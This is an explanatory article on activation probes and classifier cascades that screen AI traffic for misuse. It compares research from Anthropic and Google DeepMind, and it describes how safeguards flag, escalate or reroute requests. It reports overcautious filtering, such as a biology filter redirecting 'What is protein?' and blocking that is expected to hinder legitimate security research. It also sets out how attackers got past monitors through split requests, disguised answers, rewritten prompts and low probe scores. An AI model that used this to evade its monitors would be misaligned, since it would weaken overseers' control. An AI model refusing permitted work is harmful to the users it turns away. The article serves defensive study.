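A targeted request that scores below $\tau_1$ never reaches the second classifier, so the operator has a reason to set $\tau_1$ low. Suppose a lower threshold lets the probe catch 99 of the 100 targeted requests at a false positive rate of 5%. The second classifier then receives about 50,000 harmless requests. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the cascade flags 89 targeted requests and 500 harmless ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. To benefit from the lower threshold, the operator needs a more selective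 second classifier. If that classifier had a false positive rate of 0.1% and the cascade still flagged 89 targeted requests, it would flag only 50 harmless ones, and 64% of its flags would be correct.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, tests a cascade that sends requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower judge. On 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, the fast first stage took about 8 milliseconds per request. The cascade caught 94.4% of the harmful requests and used the judge for a third of all requests. The judge alone caught more at a similar false positive rate, so the cascade saved computation but didn't improve detection. The saving could be quite different on ordinary traffic, because nine-tenths of the test requests were harmful. The test also can't measure a false positive rate as low as 0.1%, since one false alarm among 210 harmless requests is a rate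 of 0.5%.

### Reusing the main model's work

How much a cascade saves depends on its first stage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper replacement for Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic trains these separate language models to recognise dangerous requests, using artificial examples written to fit a list of rules (the "constitution"). Using a smaller Claude model to guard a larger one this way added about 25% to the cost of running the larger model.

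The researchers trained their detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. They tried three linear probes on the main model's activations:

- The *mean probe* averages the activations over all tokens and scores the average.
- The *moving-average probe* uses the same weights but scores each token separately. It then keeps a running average, in which each new token's score counts for half, and takes the highest value that this average reaches.
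- The *suffix probe* adds a question after the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the activation at the end of the question.

The mean and the running average can give very different results on a long prompt. Suppose 998 tokens score 0.1 and two neighbouring tokens score 0.9. The mean is 0.102, so the two suspicious tokens barely raise it. The running average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.7, which a threshold could easily catch.

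The researchers also tried retraining only the last layer or layers of the main model as a classifier. The retrained layers run as a separate branch, so they don't affect the model's answers. For comparison, the researchers trained complete smaller models from the same family, which took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute to run as the main model.

The test set included disguised versions of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range most relevant to a live service.

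| Detector | Illustrative cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% model |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly better than the 25% model |

Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. On data like the training set, the partly retrained models had a higher loss than fully trained models that had similar test results. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the main model's larger size helps its activations generalise to unfamiliar prompts. The compute figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential, but a probe clearly needs much less compute than even the smallest separate model.

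The suffix probe uses extra compute to process the added question. *Prompted to Discriminate* recommends a suffix of only 29 tokens, and the probe reuses the computation the model has already done on the user's prompt. Asking for a classification improves the ranking of prompts even when the class names are placeholders. Naming the real classes, "malicious" and "benign", helps the probe catch more malicious prompts at low false positive rates, which a first stage needs in order to escalate few requests.

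For the two-stage tests, the researchers used the fully trained main model as the second classifier. They calculated the cost as

$$C = C_1 + f C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. With a probe at 0.1% and a second stage that costs as much as the main model, escalating 5% of harmless requests brings the total to 5.1%. In the tests, a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

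Some cascades did slightly better than the second classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different errors. At a low enough threshold, the probe screened out many harmless requests that the second classifier would have flagged, but few harmful requests that the second classifier would have caught.

This advantage may not hold against a determined attacker. The people who wrote the attack prompts were targeting other models and did not know about these detectors. An attacker who learns to keep the probe's score low does not have to get past the stronger classifier.

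### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a system for live traffic and had people attack it. The system screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Earlier classifiers read the request and the answer separately, and attackers got past them by breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. The new classifiers read the two together and keep checking while the model writes.

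At each token $t$, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one list $\psi_t$ and calculates a raw score $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. Even for a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes well under a million operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm, because one high score can stop the whole answer. During training, the system therefore averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

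$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and the other 15 each score −1, the average is about −0.4, so the single high score does not make the text look harmful. In use, the probe switches to a running average, which requires storing only one number.

Training has another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it is finished. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one becomes harmful later. An ordinary training loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

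$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

so that tokens with high scores count most. In a harmful exchange with average scores of −2, −2 and 3, the third position has about 99% of the weight, and training barely penalises the probe for treating the first two as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had attacked earlier systems. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks when it used all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers. It did worse with fewer layers, without the averaging, or without the weighted loss. It outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had built from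 Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it still had trouble with hard negatives.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, and this kind of difference makes a second check useful. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the test data, which could have inflated the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

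### From the probe to the final decision

In the complete system, the probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the system calculates

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The combined score is −0.25, which is below a final threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. Because the formula includes the probe's score, a high probe score can still lead to a refusal when the classifier's score is only slightly negative.

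Anthropic ran this system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received, leaving a final flag rate of 0.05%. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If only 100 of those million requests were targeted, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct. Anthropic does not know how many requests were actually targeted, and the flag rate does not measure how many the system missed.

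*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review of new research, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently developed very similar designs. In Kramár and colleagues' version, a language model classifies about 8% of test cases.

### Which savings belong to which system

The conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036%, not the 40-fold saving and 0.05% in the full paper. The abstract's figures describe an earlier cascade that uses no probe. Its first stage is a separate language model about a third the size of the second. The full paper compares four systems:

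| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

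Both savings are relative to the single exchange classifier in the second row. The cascade accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold saving, because a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier cut compute threefold by itself. The two-model cascade ran its first stage on all traffic and its second stage on about 10% of it. The first stage used 77% of the cascade's compute.

A probe removes most of that compute. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-model cascade uses about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The probe system uses 0.055 units, since the probe itself adds almost nothing. That is about 8 times less, which matches the reported reduction between the two cascades.

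The size of the drop in refusals depends on which older system is the baseline. Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% the company reported for the original classifiers in 2025. The paper's own version of the last-generation system refused 0.073% of live requests, and compared with that, the drop is about a third. The probe system also refused more requests than the cascade without a probe, so its main advantage is that it needs less computation. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

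The probe system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, meaning attack methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. But this rate is based on only one such vulnerability, found in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. At the last generation's rate, the expected number in that many attempts would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the probe system is more robust than the two-model cascade is even weaker, because the expected number at the cascade's rate would be 1.7.

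No participant in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions for either cascade. Expert attackers outside the programme did find such methods for the two-model cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifiers work perfectly.

### Monitoring high-stakes conversations

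A cascade can also select conversations for closer attention without blocking anyone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations that could have serious consequences, whether or not they involve bad intent. A patient asking about a dangerous drug interaction and someone planning a crime might both count.

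The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short training texts. When they asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, certain words revealed which were which. They therefore asked first for pairs of situations in the same field, such as a class discovering illegal chemical dumping and a class making compost. GPT-4o then turned the situations into texts of varying length, tone and style in English, French, German and Hindi. The researchers removed ambiguous texts and those that a word-counting classifier could classify from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

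The main probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. It has two learned directions, $q$ and $v$, and calculates

$$s = \sum_t a_t\, (v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q \cdot x_{t'}}}$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The direction $v$ measures how high the stakes seem at each token, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. In an example about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high-stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" had more weight, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes. An attention probe of this kind can therefore take account of context, though it may also give an innocent-sounding phrase too much weight.

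McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six datasets that weren't used to create the artificial training set, including medical notes, requests to use software tools and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUROC was 0.916, far higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies. Within the artificial data, probes trained on texts of one language, tone or length worked about as well on the others, so they apparently didn't depend on the vocabulary of one language.

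However, the probes transferred better to some datasets than to others. On one collection of harmful prompts, they beat every separate language model except a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. On the mental health data, they did worse than almost all of them, and the researchers don't know why. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. Its labels showed substantial agreement with human labels, but the researchers had discarded the ambiguous cases that a real monitor would have to handle.

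Adding examples from the conversations to be monitored improved the probes a great deal. As few as 32 helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. An operator might therefore start with artificial data and then label a few dozen real conversations.

Without such examples, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues report that it averaged an AUROC of 0.929 in one comparison and 0.970 in another. The probe matched or beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.877 and 0.916 in the same comparisons. Rereading the text with the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token, while the probe takes about 16,000, a million times fewer.

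At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, about 30% of the conversations the probe flagged would be high-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could accept a false positive rate of 20% to 40% in order to catch many more harmful conversations. The second stage would then have to check that share of the harmless conversations too. A small language model might manage this volume, but human reviewers could not.

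McKenzie and colleagues' own cascade instead sent a fixed percentage of conversations, those with scores closest to the median, to a language model and averaged the two scores. One such cascade, using a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the conversations, performed as well as that model did on all of them. This selection rule worked because half of each test set was high-stakes, so the median score was close to the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. If only 100 of a million requests were targeted, the median request would be an ordinary harmless one, and the rule would send the wrong cases to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this method for real use.

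Anthropic added probes for cybersecurity misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described them as a way for the company's safety team to detect and respond to specific harms at scale. They said Anthropic might also begin blocking traffic in real time, and that this would hinder some legitimate security research.

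## How well does a probe for one topic hold up on long prompts, conversations and disguised requests?

A probe trained on short prompts can miss nearly every attack in long ones. Google DeepMind researchers found this while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they largely fixed it by changing how the probe combines scores from individual tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the one they selected missed 3%. The selected probe missed far more attacks when they unfolded over several messages (26%) or when another model had rewritten the requests to disguise them (42%).

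### What the Google probes had to detect

Kramár and colleagues (January 2026) trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's answer. Because live traffic never quite matches training data, the researchers tested the probes on nine kinds of data, including four they had left out of training.

| Test data | Content | In training? |
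|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests unrelated to security | Yes, similar prompts |
| Short hard negatives | Questions about past breaches, requests to check code for flaws | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Artificial conversations about security that stay harmless | Yes |
| Long ordinary prompts | A coding request plus whole code repositories, over 900,000 tokens on average | No |
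| Short attacks | Direct requests for help with an attack | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Artificial conversations that start harmless and become malicious | Yes |
| Long attacks | A malicious request before, after or among code repositories | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered with published jailbreaks | No |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote to disguise them | No |

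Even the kinds of data used in both training and testing differed somewhat between the two. The ordinary traffic in the training and test sets came from different Google services. All the ordinary test prompts were about coding, which is probably easier to mistake for hacking than general chat is.

The training set was small. An appendix lists 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. It lists no hard negatives, although the main text includes both kinds of them in the training data, so it is unclear how many the probes were trained on.

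Security experts labelled the short attacks and the short hard negatives, but they need a rule for borderline requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes five ratings: how directly an answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how useful the answer is for defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests. One example is a request to collect credentials from cloud storage and delete the audit logs. Adding an openly malicious introduction changes the request's stated intent but not its technical content, so the ratings depend on the content. If labels were based on purpose, a probe would get contradictory examples whenever a developer and an attacker sent the same request.

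### Five ways to combine token scores

A probe that scores every token has to turn as many as a million scores into one. Let $x_j$ be the activation at token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. The mean probe takes the average score:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

The moving-average probe from Anthropic's cascade tests takes the highest value of a running average $m_j$:

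$$m_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot x_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\, m_{j-1}, \qquad f_{\text{moving}} = \max_j m_j$$

The other three designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list $y_j$. The attention probe resembles the one for high-stakes conversations, but Kramár and colleagues usually add together ten weighted averages, called heads:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{10} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

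In each head, $v_h$ determines a token's score and $q_h$ determines its weight. This looks slow to recalculate as a conversation grows, but Kramár and colleagues show that each head can update its average $A$ from the new token alone:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_h \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The system has to store only two numbers per head.

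*MultiMax*, which Kramár and colleagues designed for long prompts, replaces each head's average with its highest token score:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{10} \max_j\, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Their *maximum of rolling means* is a compromise between the two. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest one. For a single head,

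$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

### Why averaging fails on long prompts

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and a probe flags any prompt with a score above zero. Ten adjacent tokens contain a malicious request and score +6, and the other 990 score −1. The mean is

$$\frac{990 \times (-1) + 10 \times 6}{1000} = -0.93$$

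so the mean probe lets the prompt through. The best ten-token window scores 6, and the moving average reaches 5.99.

An attention probe could catch the request by giving its tokens more weight. Each of the ten tokens would need more than 16.5 times the weight of an ordinary token to raise the average above zero, and about 15,000 times in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Because the weights are exponential in $q \cdot y$, the gap in $q \cdot y$ between malicious and ordinary tokens would have to grow from 2.8 to 9.6. A probe can fit short training prompts well without so large a gap.

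The attention probe's results fit this explanation. It missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. It flagged none of the long harmless prompts in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write that it flags too many long prompts.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a prompt with 100,000 windows has a false alarm with probability

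$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

With 900,000 windows, the probability is 59%. Neighbouring windows share tokens, so the real probabilities would be lower but would still rise with length. A 20-head version of MultiMax caught every long attack in the tests but also flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

The researchers set thresholds using only short prompts, which probably made this worse, because the highest score among a few hundred tokens is usually lower than the highest among 900,000. A rolling window helps because a single odd token is less likely to trigger it than several in a row.

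### Results on Gemini

The table gives error rates in percent, with false positives in the first four rows and missed attacks in the next five. The last column gives the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the same prompts.

| | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
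| Short hard negatives | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 4.70 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 7.76 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 15.31 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 30.50 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
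| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 5.17 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Rewritten attacks | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 44.78 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Weighted error | 6.18 | 8.63 | 3.53 | 5.35 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The rolling-means probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, wrongly flagged fewer hard negatives than Flash, both in short prompts and in conversations. It also missed fewer long attacks, but the difference may be only seven prompts. The published rates for long attacks all fit a test set of 231, in which case the probe missed seven and Flash missed 14. The rates for multi-turn hard negatives fit a set of 61. With a set that small, seven wrong flags would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 22%.

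Training on long prompts is another way to fix the problem. An attention probe trained on them missed 1.34% of the long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.38%. But the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips at once, and training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts. The rolling-means probe's error was nearly as low after training on short prompts alone.

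AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, was also used to search for better designs. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at taking the highest token score. Its final design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The probes trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to judge candidate designs, so this result is not a clean test of how well training on short prompts carries over to long ones.

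A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. Picking the best run instead of a typical one usually lowered the weighted error by about 0.3 percentage points, while typical runs of the best design had a weighted error about 3.9 points lower than typical runs of the mean probe.

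When training and test data came from the same source, the attention probe had a median AUROC of roughly 0.98 on a set of public classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression. An operator whose traffic closely resembles the training data may therefore not need a maximum.

### Long prompts in other models

Independent tests on open models support the dilution account. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, hid passages containing personal data in 2,048-token documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to identify those documents. A probe that used one averaged activation was right 72% of the time, while MultiMax was right on all 100 test documents. The gap was much smaller on a set of mostly very short prompts labelled safe or unsafe, where the averaging probe scored 74.1% and MultiMax 80.5%.

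However, an operator can't simply switch an existing probe to using the highest score across all tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tried this with directions fitted at the last token. In all six comparisons it worked worse than reading only the last token, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10, probably because activations in the middle of a text are distributed differently from those at the end. Kramár and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a probe with attention but tested it with a maximum. The probe flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts.

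Length can also shift the activations themselves. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a nearest-neighbour detector that compares a prompt's last-token activations with those of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. When the examples were short, the detector's average AUROC for harmful content in two small models fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. In a separate test on whether an answer agrees with a document, the average activations of long harmless prompts and short harmless examples pointed in quite different directions. For Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.84 for new short prompts.

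Ronchetti tried to correct both problems without training. Comparing long prompts with long examples raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.722. Reading an activation at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores then raised it to 0.828. The first correction helped much less on the test of answers and documents, where AUROC on long prompts rose only from 0.556 to 0.607. Checking an answer against a document requires comparing distant parts of the text, so any single passage may contain little for a detector to pick up.

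### Choosing a threshold by weighted error

Each probe in the Google study needed one threshold for all nine kinds of data. Kramár and colleagues chose the one with the lowest weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on their validation data:

$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The researchers reason that attacks are rare, that ordinary users should almost never trigger the probe, and that an occasional wrong flag on a security question is acceptable.

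The weights apply to rates, so they can mislead about how much each mistake counts. If a million requests include 100 attacks, one more miss raises the miss rate by one percentage point, which adds as much to the weighted error as about 1,000 more wrong flags.

If a million requests included 100 short attacks, the rolling-means probe would catch 91 of them at the rates in the table. It would also wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of its flags would be correct. General chat might cause fewer false alarms than these coding prompts.

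An alternative is to set a maximum false positive rate first. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) assumes that human review capacity is limited, caps the false positive rate at 10%, and compares monitors by how much misuse they catch within that limit. This makes the review workload explicit, but a 10% limit would still allow about 100,000 wrong flags per million requests, so a large service would need a much lower one.

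The choice of weights also determines which classifier looks best. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the rolling-means probe, scored with MultiMax during testing, outperforms all the language models. But in their table its weighted error is 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 2.21% of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe beats only the smallest model, Flash Lite, whose error is 3.71%.

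The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weight, two rolling-means probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%. But the version named in the text had an error of 0.95%, slightly worse than Pro's even with the earlier weight. The lower weight also favoured thresholds that flag fewer prompts, so the selected probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7% and missed 69.61% of rewritten attacks instead of 42.46%.

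The weighted errors in the table are hard to reproduce. Applying the stated weights to all nine published rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, while the table lists 2.04% and 2.64%. Flash still has the lowest error of any classifier in the study under this calculation, so the recalculated figures don't support the claim either.

### Sending doubtful requests to Gemini

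Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The best version sent about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

To find the two thresholds, the researchers start by sending every request to Flash. They then let the probe decide the lowest-scoring requests (no flag) and the highest-scoring ones (flag), at each step making the change that adds the least error per call saved. Some changes reduce the error, because the probe is right about some requests that Flash gets wrong. Sending Flash more requests than the optimal number therefore makes the cascade both more expensive and less accurate.

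The improvement is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals are wide, and those of most cascades and single classifiers overlap. The intervals also measure different things for probes and for Flash. A probe's interval shows how much the result might change if the researchers repeated the 100 training runs, but it leaves out the uncertainty from small test sets, which is all that Flash's interval includes.

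Kramár and colleagues chose the best cascade using the test results, so it may perform slightly worse on new data. They consider this harmless because they varied so little. Their figures for the share of requests sent to Flash are also inconsistent, since an appendix gives about 3% for the same cascade.

In these tests, Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every cost level, so a larger model is not necessarily the better choice for doubtful requests, at least with the prompt the researchers used.

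### Conversations and disguised requests

The designs that solved most of the long-prompt problem helped less with conversations. The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations, so it was apparently detecting little more than the topic. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so it had few examples of how a conversation turns malicious.

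A probe that reads only a short window may also miss a conversation in which each message is harmless by itself but the messages together lead towards a harmful result. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which describes a filter to protect private information, adds a measure called *activation velocity* for such cases. The filter records an activation after each turn and uses the change since the previous turn as a further signal.

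Results from single prompts don't show whether a probe will work on conversations. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports probes that work better on unfamiliar datasets, but all its tests use chat-style prompts. The paper says it is a conjecture that the results would extend to multi-turn conversations, records of tool use, or inputs full of tables and code.

On disguised requests, the selected probe did better than Flash against known jailbreaks but worse against attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. The probe missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data, while Flash missed 8.74%. Of the rewritten attacks, the probe missed 42.46%, Flash missed 20.65% and Pro itself missed 33.87%. Rewriting can make a request harmless, so the researchers used another model to check that the answers to these prompts were still harmful. Deliberate evasion remains an unsolved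 problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

A probe that handles one kind of change well can still fail on another. An early AlphaEvolve design had a weighted error close to the selected probe's (2.87%) but missed 42.28% of the known jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained probes on one collection of safe and unsafe prompts and tested them on another. MultiMax was the most accurate probe on the collection it was trained on, at 80.5%, but its accuracy fell to 69.0% on the other, no better than a simple last-token probe's.

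Their own design held up better, scoring 78.2% on the first collection and 79.0% on the second. It uses a small module that many recent models already have for drafting several tokens ahead. The researchers give this module a learned input at the end of the prompt and classify its output. The module can draw on the whole prompt through attention, so the probe doesn't need a separate rule for combining token scores. But the comparison covers one model and one pair of datasets, and most of the prompts were short.

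More such comparisons are becoming possible because developers have started to publish ready-made probes. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) lists probes for open models from more than half a dozen families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The probe for a 600-million-parameter Qwen model has 2.2 million parameters. Google's probes are harder for outsiders to check. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, but they give no error rates from that deployment.

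## What happens when flagged questions go to a weaker model?

A wrong flag does less harm if the user still gets an answer from another model. Anthropic has relied on this since it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, sending flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects to a less capable Claude model. This let it offer the public a model it considered too dangerous to release without restrictions. At first, even "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model. Anthropic has since narrowed the filter, and its own tests found about 85% fewer biology requests being redirected. It gives no figure for how many dangerous biology requests the narrower filter misses.

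### What the classifiers look for and what they read

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models says Fable 5's new classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). Older classifiers still block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

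Anthropic deliberately made the biology filter broad, sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. In its launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow list of weapons questions was enough. Its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps researchers design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

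According to the system card, the cybersecurity safeguards work as in Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe on the model's activations that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, it trained a new probe for that model on the same data.

Anthropic is less specific about the classifiers for subjects other than cybersecurity. The launch post calls them "separate AI systems", and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls them "smaller, automated AI systems". Either phrase could describe a text classifier, a probe or a cascade of both, and neither post says whether the biology classifier reads activations. Routing by activations in Fable 5 is therefore confirmed only for cybersecurity.

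### When and how the switch happens

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. They also continue while the model writes. In cybersecurity, a flagged prompt must reach Fable 5, because the probe needs that model's own activations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly says that flagged prompts never reached it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on a browser component, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

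In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model reruns the flagged request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the flagged text may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation so they can edit the message.

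By default, the API, Anthropic's service for other companies' software, blocks a flagged question and gives the developer a reason. To have Opus answer instead, developers have to request the fallback in every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that retry buttons and secondary agents often build their own requests and can leave this setting out. If the block comes partway through an answer, Opus continues from the text already written. Later turns may go straight to Opus with no marker in the answer, so developers have to check the usage record to know which model replied, and their customers may never find out.

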